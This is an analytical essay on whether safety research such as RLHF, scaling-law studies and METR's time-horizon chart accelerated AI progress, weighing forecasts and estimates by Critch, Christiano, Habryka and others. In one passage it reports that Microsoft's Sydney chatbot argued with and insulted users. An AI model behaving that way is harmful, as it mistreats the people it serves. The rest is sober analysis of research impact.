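People worried about that possibility had been writing about it since at least 2020. In June of that year, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) considered how each of 29 directions for AI research might help prevent human extinction and what harmful side effects it might have. Preference learning was the sixth. An early reader of the report raised a concern that applies directly to preference learning, which was that learning how to get one AI system to obey one person could speed up the deployment of powerful systems before anyone had worked out how to manage a world containing many of them. Critch and Krueger called their way of assessing side effects "highly rudimentary", and they offered readers issues to consider rather than predictions that could be scored.

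Andrew Critch was much blunter in a forum post later in 2020. Critch scored ten research areas out of 10 on how much they helped prevent extinction and how neglected they were. Preference learning got 1 for helpfulness, tied for lowest with one other area. Its neglect score fell from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, and Critch forecast a score of 0 for 2030.

His reasons mainly concerned commercial demand. He thought preference learning would most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to make products they wanted to use or advertisements they wanted to click on. Advertisers had always needed this and would keep paying for it, so he thought progress would get products to market faster. He likewise expected alignment research in general to hasten the deployment of powerful AI, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties about it. In a footnote, he compared this worry to one from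 2011, when he became convinced that deep learning was about to take off. He now had the same feeling about preference learning and alignment, and expected them to take off in the 2020s and 2030s.

This is the best forecast in the record because Critch got the direction and the commercial motive right. The numbers are less impressive, because all ten areas in the table become less neglected between 2020 and 2030, and preference learning falls by only one point. It stands out only for its 2020 neglect score, which is the lowest of the ten. That score is a judgment about the field in 2020, not a forecast, and it looks too low for RLHF specifically. Critch was looking at advertisers, who had worked hard on predicting what people like, but very few groups were training language models on human choices.

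He also knew that his readers would disagree. He wrote that this was "not a popular opinion" and apologised to anyone he had offended, which is evidence that the commercial value of RLHF was not common knowledge among safety researchers in 2020.

Critch made a similar argument about research on helping AI cope with unfamiliar situations, saying that companies would use it to release products sooner. In the comments, one reader objected that companies weigh reliability against other things, such as speed, so some of the benefit would go into making the released products more reliable. Critch answered that reliability dominates the decision so heavily that progress on it mostly just brings the release forward "a bit", which is about as close as he came to estimating the size of the effect.

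The next spring, Christiano listed five ways his research might have done harm, and put hastening dangerous AI last. He thought it most plausible that he had crowded out people who would have done better work on alignment, or had left the field confused and its standards low. He ranked persuading people of things that were wrong second, and making people less worried about alignment than they should be further down.

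The question assumed that the work had done harm, so his ranking shows how he compared five harms with one another, not how probable he thought any of them was. It would be unfair to read it as a prediction that RLHF wouldn't speed things up. Still, a researcher who expected his method to set off a rush of commercial investment within two years would probably not have put that explanation last. The first four harms would have come about through his influence on what other people thought or worked on, and only the last through what his techniques could do.

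The InstructGPT results made the commercial value of preference learning hard to miss. Soon after they came out, Eric Chu, an alumnus of the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* that the work would be "a big deal" and that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", citing equal performance from a model about a hundred times smaller. Chu was right that people focused on capabilities would care, but he slightly overstated the result. Raters had judged how well the answers served the user, and a small model doesn't gain a large one's knowledge by becoming more helpful.

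### How the predictions score

The table sets these statements against the four things a forecast can get right, and includes the June 2022 warning from Hendrycks and Mazeika.

| Date | Source | That it would happen | How | How large | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Yes | Partly: reinforcement learning for practical tasks | No | No |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | Yes: better dialogue | No | No |
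| 2020 | Critch | Yes | Mostly: products released sooner, but with advertising in mind | No | 2020s and 2030s |
| Spring 2021 | Christiano | As a possibility, ranked last of five | Yes: more incentive to build and deploy AI | No | No |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Yes, already measured | Yes: more useful to customers | For usefulness only: more than a hundredfold increase in size | Already happening |
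| 2022 | *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* | Yes | Partly: the same performance from smaller models | "A big deal" | No |
| June 2022 | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Yes, but only that it "can" | Partly: users prefer smarter models | No | No |

People did foresee that preference learning would make AI more useful, and several had a fair idea how. But nobody in the table estimated how much money RLHF might bring into AI or how much sooner anything would happen because of it. The only figure for the size of the effect comes from an experiment that OpenAI had already run, and it measures how much raters liked the answers. The only forecast of timing covers a twenty-year period.

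Even the full columns deserve some suspicion, because the statements were chosen with hindsight and some of them carried no risk for the people who made them. Researchers who describe a method as useful are also promoting it. Critch's forecast is stronger evidence than the others because he was arguing against his audience and because he rated preference learning below other kinds of safety research. A funder who had read him in 2020 would have had reason to treat preference learning differently from work on the basic theory of agents, which he expected to remain neglected.

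The table also leaves out the people who expected very little to happen. They must have existed, because Critch apologised to them, but people rarely write a post to say that a line of research won't have much effect on the economy. Most of what survives of their case comes from someone who disagreed with it.

### "Companies would already be doing it"

The table omits Habryka's recollection that he warned colleagues about RLHF's commercial value, because he gave it after ChatGPT's release. He said that some of the conversations took place online and that it might be worth checking the old comments.

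He remembered running into the argument, which he attributed to Christiano, that if RLHF were holding back commercial AI, people who wanted to make money from AI would already be working on it. Christiano's own explanation was that his team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important.

The argument is a good starting point. Most ideas that companies ignore aren't worth much to them, and someone who applied the argument to every safety project of the past decade would probably have been right far more often than wrong. But it was wrong about preference learning, for reasons that people could have noticed at the time.

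The argument from the lack of competitors assumes that companies had looked at the idea and seen its value. Christiano recalled that most researchers had dismissed it as impractical. If he was right, the lack of competitors reflected only that belief, and his team had published evidence against it.

The argument also applies to a single moment, while the value of RLHF was changing quickly. RLHF can only bring out what the underlying model is able to do. In 2017 language models were too weak for it to be worth scaling up, in 2019 it produced a model that copied sentences, and by 2020 it was producing summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. A company that ignored RLHF in 2019 may have made a sensible decision given the models it had, but no one could have inferred from that what the company would want three years later, with much better models. A forecaster would have done better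 to ask how good language models had to become before RLHF was worth using, and how soon they would get there.

By 2021, companies had started using preference learning. OpenAI was training models on requests from its own customers, and others had been close for some time. Ziegler and colleagues cited another group that was training a summariser on human ratings at the same time, and two more that had trained dialogue systems on people's reactions. Ouyang and colleagues noted that businesses commonly used human data to adapt models to their own needs. So there was already demand for models that did what people wanted, and InstructGPT was new in doing this for almost any request.

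According to Habryka, some of the people who made this argument also said that their work on RLHF mattered because it probably wouldn't happen otherwise. Both claims can be true if the work is valuable for safety and nearly worthless to business. That is plausible for a mathematical theory of agents, but much less so for a method for making a model do what its users ask. If other researchers had simply overlooked RLHF, they could have overlooked its commercial value as well.

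The same reasoning is stronger for the period after November 2022. Once companies could see from ChatGPT how much such a product could earn, they had an obvious reason to copy it.

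## How much RLHF sped up AI progress

RLHF probably brought AI progress forward by a few weeks. This figure is based on rough estimates, and the published ones range from a few days to about two months. Most come from an early 2023 exchange between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka in the comments under Christiano's essay defending his work on RLHF. Both offered their numbers as guesses, and they agreed on more than their tone suggested.

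### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

Habryka began by guessing that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Good chips, the transformer, GPT-3 and the existence of OpenAI had also affected investment, and he thought that if each cause got credit on this scale, the total would far exceed actual investment. He later took part of this back, because the squares of independent effects add up to the square of the total variation, so the effects themselves can sum to much more than that variation. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

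Much of the disagreement was about how much was invested in AI overall. Habryka estimated that AI investment in 2023 was $200 to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google. He guessed that the total varied by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation, or $50 to $125 billion, depended on how well products did. ChatGPT would have to account for $10 billion, or 8 to 20%, of that, which he found easy to believe of the most successful AI product so far. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high, because a company investing $50 billion in one year would have to hire about 55,000 people. This commenter guessed that all the major companies together had invested $50 billion.

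Compared with Habryka's total, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5%, a figure Christiano said he could probably accept. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI one or two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if it lasted only one year. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release sped up powerful AI by one to four weeks.

That conversion is consistent with Christiano's rule of thumb that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by about 3%. If extra investment has the same effect, 2 to 5% more would speed up progress by 0.6 to 1.5%, or about 0.3 to 0.8 weeks per year. Over three years, that would add up to about one to two weeks.

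Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks from the same $10 billion. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go into building general AI more directly than most AI investment does, so he gave each dollar three to five times the weight. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Added investment | About $10 billion, once they agreed on the total | About $10 billion |
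| Share of all AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Weight of each added dollar | No extra weight | 3–5 times the average |
| Effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of that effect | Small, because imitation would have worked nearly as well | At least half |

Most of the gap between Habryka's estimate and Christiano's comes from Habryka counting each of ChatGPT's dollars four times. Without that weight, his figure falls to between 1.6 and 5.3 weeks, which is close to Christiano's. Some extra weight is reasonable, since a carmaker's spending on driver assistance does little for language models. A weight of four is equivalent to assuming that only a quarter of the $200 to $500 billion was relevant. But Habryka said he was very unsure of the weight, and nobody has measured it.

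He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI's staff had also underestimated how popular it would be. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, but when some of the staff bet on how many people would try it in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee.

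### How long the world would have waited

Christiano suggested that a better question was how much money ChatGPT had brought forward and by how long. He thought GPT-4 would probably have caused the same surprise if ChatGPT had not. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

If the extra 2 to 5% lasted only for those 15 weeks, Christiano's rule of thumb gives a gain of roughly one day. Habryka's weights raise that to between two and eight days. These numbers are too low if investment attracts more investment, because a boom that starts 15 weeks early could leave companies spending more at every later date. Even then, no advance should arrive more than 15 weeks early, and most would gain less, since higher spending doesn't speed up everything equally. So if GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, the top of Habryka's range is about the most that ChatGPT could have sped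 up progress.

Some of the speedup may also have been temporary. Christiano argued that if people had underestimated AI for longer, progress would have been slower at first and then faster once they noticed, cancelling out most of the delay.

In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.2 to 0.5% of four years (1,461 days) is three to seven days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top ten. If each of the 100 had contributed 0.3%, together they would account for 30% of progress, which is believable for a small field.

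However, the footnote covers only Christiano, and several other people led or carried out large parts of the RLHF work. If he deserves a quarter of the credit, the same reasoning gives a speedup of 12 to 29 days for the whole effort, minus whatever part of his estimate came from training language models.

These figures also test Christiano's argument that safety researchers are too small a group to matter much. He had put the speed-up from all safety research at less than 1%, or about five weeks over ten years. Half of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT is four to eight weeks, so RLHF alone would account for most or all of those five weeks. Half of Christiano's own estimate is well under five weeks.

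### What OpenAI could have released instead

RLHF's share of the credit depends on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made without it. According to the textbook RLHF Book, the biggest question about RLHF is what it adds to a model, and that is still hard to answer.

Two versions of GPT-3.5 allow a nearly direct comparison between RLHF and training a model to imitate good answers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and the model's own answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) compared the two on nine kinds of language-understanding task. The RLHF model did about as well on most of them, but was worse at telling whether a review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing. Christiano had also seen comparisons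 in which the difference was real but modest.

The gap between the models was larger when users gave them less help. In *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the data-labelling company Scale tested both on classifying 250 Yelp reviews. With four worked examples in the request, the older model, text-davinci-002, got 91.6% right and the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, the RLHF model scored more than 30% higher than the older one and roughly matched the older model's score with examples. The RLHF model could also write rhyming poems, which the older model mostly couldn't, but it was wordier, averaging 42 words in its one-sentence summaries against the older model's 23. Scale had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in the result, but it also published the results that favoured the older model.

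The result without examples is the most relevant to ChatGPT, because users rarely type four worked examples before asking a question. It supports Habryka's view more strongly than the tests by Ye and colleagues do. Standard tests also don't measure how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it say something offensive or harmful.

Text-davinci-002 already used human ratings, so comparing it with text-davinci-003 shows only what the reinforcement learning added. Someone who counts the whole InstructGPT project as safety research would need a cruder comparison, such as with a model trained only on written instructions and answers. Google and others were building such models at about the same time.

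OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free, simple website, which mattered too. Developers had been able to use instruction-following versions of GPT-3.5 for months without causing a sensation, and text-davinci-003 came out two days before ChatGPT. Liam Fedus, who worked on the chatbot, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team hadn't wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". But one early user who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out, so the website can't fully explain its success.

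### Sydney

Microsoft ran an accidental experiment in February 2023 when it added a chatbot codenamed Sydney to its search engine, Bing. Sydney argued with users and insulted some. Fortune (2023) reported on its "dark, creepy turn" in a conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, who admitted pushing it.

Microsoft later confirmed that its Sydney chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Outsiders inferred from Sydney's behaviour, and from Microsoft's descriptions of the training, that Microsoft had tuned it on sample conversations with little or no RLHF. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without more training. Habryka concluded that Sydney wasn't a viable product, and that RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell.

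Christiano thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's chatbot LaMDA did, although Google had also trained LaMDA without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, so it read what people were posting about it. In long conversations, it lost track of who had said what. It also isn't certain that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. A later New Yorker article described hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers for Microsoft, but didn't make clear whether they did this before the launch.

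Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF, and he seems to have been right. In early March, a Microsoft executive said that Bing's new chat modes used RLHF-trained models, among other changes. Microsoft has since credited RLHF with "step-function improvements" in the quality of AI responses.

Still, Microsoft kept Bing online. It limited conversations to five turns, put up with the bad publicity and had RLHF-trained models running within about a month of the launch. It could move that quickly because its partner, OpenAI, had years of experience with the method. Sydney is therefore good evidence that RLHF made chatbots safer to release, but it is little help in estimating how long a company would have needed to invent RLHF on its own.

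### Who else would have done it

Christiano's candidate was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. Christiano thought he would obviously have tried RLHF or something just as good. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to sell AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no ties to Christiano's.

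Few companies besides OpenAI worked on RLHF between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Habryka knew only of Anthropic, and put the gap between the releases at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind's staff had helped invent the method, and Geoffrey Irving moved there after starting OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. In spring 2023 the main users were still OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, though many other companies were trying to catch up. By the end of that year, researchers outside these companies had published free software for applying RLHF to models with 70 billion parameters.

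Companies copied RLHF quickly once ChatGPT had shown its value, but there is little sign that anyone was about to discover it independently. Schulman has given a reason to think that independent discovery can take a long time. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he thinks a small team with full hindsight could have built something as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, a hugely valuable product went unbuilt for about three years because nobody had worked out how to build it. Conjecture, an AI company that criticised Christiano's essay, made a similar but more general objection, that markets aren't efficient and only approach efficiency under heavy competition.

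The better argument for replaceability is that other methods could have done much of what RLHF did. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* calls a language model before this kind of training a "glorified autocomplete". The earliest chatbot training taught models to answer a question instead of continuing the text, and models can learn that by imitation. Developers could also have labelled a model's outputs by quality, trained it on all of them, and then asked it for outputs with the best label.

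A more elegant substitute arrived in May 2023, when researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. RLHF trains a model to maximise r − β log(π/ρ), its reward minus the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model that does this best must satisfy

r = β log(π/ρ) + a constant

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given request. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the constant cancel, leaving

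P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B))]))

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the language models themselves assign, so developers can adjust the model directly until it gives a high probability to the choices people made.

This shows that a model can learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, but the Stanford team started from RLHF's two formulas and used the same kind of human choices, so it doesn't show that the world would have managed without RLHF. Training models to imitate the best-rated answers is better evidence of that, because OpenAI was already doing it before ChatGPT and it needs no special mathematics.

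RLHF probably deserves more than a tenth of the credit for ChatGPT's effect, given Scale's results and Sydney's behaviour. More than half seems too high, because imitation worked well and the free website mattered a lot. Estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI progress range from 1 to 16 weeks, so RLHF's share could be anywhere from less than a day to eight weeks. A week or two is a reasonable middle figure.

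### Reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check

That figure covers only RLHF's effect through ChatGPT. Since 2024, developers have made large gains with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems that a computer can mark, such as a calculation or a program that must pass tests. They replace the reward model's score r in the formula above with, for example, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and can leave the rest of the procedure much the same. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), thinks AI progress has likely sped up because models can now improve their answers by using more computing power on each task, mainly through the long chains of reasoning they learn from this training.

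If that training grew out of RLHF, the 2023 estimates left out what may be RLHF's largest effect. Some of the same people worked on both. Schulman led the work on ChatGPT and had helped to write PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In May 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that training models on longer projects, such as a whole piece of software, would make them a lot better. He said the area was so new that many easy improvements remained.

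But PPO was a general algorithm that the RLHF teams borrowed, and other people came to the new method by a different path. Ashvin Nair, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, had a background in robotics and had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, when it was training systems to play the video game Dota, according to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). Games have rewards that a computer can check, because a player wins or loses, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from such rewards in 2017. Someone who had never heard of preference learning could have tried the same thing on a language model once language models were good enough to get some answers right.

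RLHF's clearest contribution was practical. Christiano recalled that OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models required a lot of new infrastructure, and the later work showed that reinforcement learning could improve very large models without damaging them. Outsiders can't tell how much of that infrastructure OpenAI's reasoning team reused. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, an early reasoning model, without OpenAI's code, though it had years of published RLHF research to learn from.

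All this suggests that RLHF brought the newer method forward by months at most. Suppose the newer method makes AI progress 30% faster, and RLHF made it arrive two months sooner. The gain is 30% of 60 days, or 18 days, which is more than RLHF's likely gain through ChatGPT. If it arrived six months sooner, the gain would be about 54 days. Both the 30% and the head starts are made up, and better figures could change the total a lot. Critch and Hendrycks had warned about AI that pleases its users, but to forecast this second effect, someone in 2020 would have had to guess that a similar training procedure would later teach models mathematics and programming without using human preferences.

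## Scaling studies and capability measurements that guided investment

Unlike RLHF, a measurement doesn't change how models behave, so it can speed up AI only by changing what people decide to build or pay for. Critics think two kinds of measurement have done this. Scaling laws gave companies a reason to train much larger language models, and METR's chart of time horizons gave investors a reason to fund AI systems that can complete long tasks.

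### What ten times the computing power buys

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided the computing power well between model size and data, the loss followed a simple formula:

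L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days.

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. For example, OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-3, and the formula gives a loss of 1.76 for that amount. With ten times as much, the loss would be 1.57, and the probability the model typically gives the right token would rise from 17% to 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

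The return was predictable, even though it sounds poor. The trend had held over more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of a deviation in the largest models. A company could extrapolate from a few cheap models to a far larger one. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

The line can't continue for ever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a more general formula:

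L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is a lower bound on the loss, and researchers fit A and α to their measurements. The slope α varies between settings, so the law describes a particular range of experiments and isn't a universal theorem.

Two other results from 2020 were useful for planning budgets. Changing a model's proportions by a factor of 40 barely affected its loss, so spending on size seemed safer than spending on design. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data.

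The advice about data was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the computing power should make each about 3.2 times larger. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which beat a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same computing power.

### Which of these studies were safety research

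Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu had found similar curves in 2017 for translation, speech recognition, image recognition and language modelling. They suggested that engineers could use the curves to find bugs, set accuracy targets, and decide how much data to collect and what computers to build. These are ordinary engineering goals, as was the Hoffmann team's goal of getting a better model out of a fixed amount of computation.

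In *AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. They couldn't say how long this would last, but they argued that the mere possibility of rapid gains was reason to start work on safety and misuse immediately. Any rival could also see from their warning how fast the leaders were increasing their spending.

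It is less clear whether the 2020 paper had a safety motive. Its introduction describes a study of what determines language model performance and doesn't mention safety. The evidence for a safety motive comes from the people involved. Amodei, who advised the project, had also managed Christiano's first work on RLHF. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, where McCandlish is now responsible for safety as models scale up, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

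In an account quoted by Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Amodei says a group at OpenAI believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and also that "you needed something in addition to just scaling the models up", which was alignment or safety. In this account, scaling was the reason they thought safety work was urgent, rather than safety work itself. Amodei gave the account after it had become clear that scaling worked, while explaining why he had started a company. Kaplan has given a different reason for going into AI. A profile published with *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025) says he was drawn to fundamental questions about the universe, intelligence and the mind.

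Judged by stated purpose, *AI and Compute* has a reasonable claim to be safety research, and the other three studies don't. Scaling laws are a poor example of a spillover from safety research, even though people who cared a great deal about safety wrote the most famous paper on them. A critic could still count that paper against the safety community, but a funder carefully screening safety grants in 2019 would never have seen it.

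### What people expected to follow

Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "We expect that larger language models will perform better". This forecast was correct, but it did not cover what companies would do with the information.

Readers drew bolder conclusions after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 was tiny compared with what was already possible, and that larger models would keep gaining abilities nobody had specifically trained them to have. Branwen thought OpenAI's bigger rivals had the money to follow OpenAI's approach but lacked the conviction.

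In July of that year Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher, made the more exact prediction that GPT-3 would within months trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies. He feared that companies could already build far more powerful systems and hadn't realised it.

Jones was right about the direction and the mechanism but wrong about the timing. Google announced PaLM, its response to GPT-3, in April 2022. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so PaLM used about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3. Twenty months after the forecast, Google's project was still less than a tenth of the size Jones had predicted. Even so, nobody writing about preference learning before ChatGPT had estimated both size and timing. Jones could do so because scaling laws provide a basis for calculation. A model of a given size had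 a price, and the large companies could obviously afford it.

### How much difference the scaling laws made

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about this than about RLHF. Christiano already thought training language models was the most likely way safety-minded people had sped up AI. Habryka guessed that GPT-3 had increased investment in AI more than ChatGPT had, which by his figures means more than $10 billion.

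The scaling laws and GPT-3 had separate effects, but Anthropic has described a link between them. Its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* says that members of its future founding team worked out the scaling laws in 2019, and that the results were part of their justification for leading the effort to train GPT-3. Because they had the results before anyone else, keeping the paper secret wouldn't have stopped GPT-3, though it might have slowed OpenAI's competitors.

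Without these studies, the world might have waited longer for large language models, even though Baidu had published the basic idea more than two years earlier. Baidu didn't build GPT-3, and neither did Google, which had far more money than OpenAI. This suggests that the willingness to act on the scaling curve was scarce. Someone judging the 2020 paper by its novelty would have thought it easily replaceable, and might have been wrong, because it came from people who were about to spend millions of dollars acting on its findings.

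The mistake about data gives a rough idea of how much computing power a scaling study can save. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that switching from the 2020 rule to DeepMind's would let a developer reach the same loss with 1.75 times less computing power at the scale of GPT-2, and four times less at the scale of PaLM. GPT-3 and PaLM had used fewer than two tokens of data per parameter, close to what the 2020 rule recommended, while Chinchilla used about 20.

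A fourfold saving is two doublings, or about seven months of growth in companies' computing power at the pace *AI and Compute* had measured. The smaller saving is equivalent to a little under three months. These are large effects for a single paper, but that paper, Hoffmann's, was capabilities research. The comparison also doesn't mean that the 2020 study slowed AI down. Without it, developers might have trained much smaller models, or not trained such expensive ones at all.

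According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this was the only time developers did not have their training settings about right. The mistake lasted two years, during which some of the best-funded companies in the world paid up to four times what they needed to for their results. This weakens the argument that companies would already be using an idea if it were valuable to them.

### What a loss curve leaves out

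A scaling law predicts a model's loss but does not directly predict what the model can do or how much anyone will pay for it. The 2020 formula implies that a model trained with 10^26 operations, about 320 times as many as GPT-3, would have a 25% lower loss. That figure does not indicate whether the model could write a working program.

More recent data makes the gap easier to see. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three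 years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from work done after the first stage of training, especially teaching models to reason. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still regards loss as an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that comes next. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists some of the figures Kaplan released. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of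 capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These scores are only roughly comparable because the test settings differed.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records, and credited this to better algorithms. IT之家 reported that McCandlish made the same point on the same day, but added that computing power remains an important basis for AI research. Better algorithms and computing power are hard to separate, since researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which algorithms work.

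The scaling laws gave companies a strong argument for building larger models between 2020 and 2023. But a large part of the progress since then came from methods that the 2020 formula doesn't cover, which limits how much credit or blame the scaling laws deserve. Anyone who had used the formula to forecast the side effects of publishing it would have missed those methods.

### METR's chart

In March 2025 METR published a different kind of curve. Its researchers collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and timed skilled people on many of them. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

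P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is how long a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance. If β is 1, it has a 20% chance on a task four times as long as its horizon.

METR plotted each model's time horizon against its release date and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart became famous, perhaps partly because models were approaching the maximum score on older tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and others published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their results. A time horizon has no maximum, so measured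 horizons can keep rising for as long as METR can find harder tasks.

In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia published *2026*, an essay telling founders that if they bet on only one exponential curve, it should be the growing ability of AI agents to do long tasks. The essay cited METR and extended the trend, predicting that agents would reliably do tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. These dates follow from Sequoia's estimate that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes at the time. An eight-hour day is 16 times as long, which is four doublings, or 28 months at seven months per doubling.

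One of the METR paper's main authors had been trying to stop people from reading the chart this way. Writing for METR nine months after the paper came out, this author explained that a time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI system can replace half the time, not how long the system can work on its own, and that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The estimates are also very imprecise: METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of uncertainty from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The author called speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught", because METR's tasks are self-contained and most long human projects involve working with other people.

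These caveats didn't make the chart less appealing to investors, and a forecaster would have had no reason to expect them to. If horizons double every seven months, an investor doesn't need to know a particular model's horizon to within a factor of two.

### Does the chart cause what it measures?

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), a June essay by someone who had written one of METR's tasks, argues that the chart has probably increased the risk from AI. Besides Sequoia's essay, it cites Kevin Roose's report in the New York Times that optimists had seized on the chart, an Atlantic article that used the chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and an OpenAI employee's remark that global stock markets had come to depend on it. The essay argues that the public already knew roughly what AI could do from using it every day, so the chart was more useful to companies and investors.

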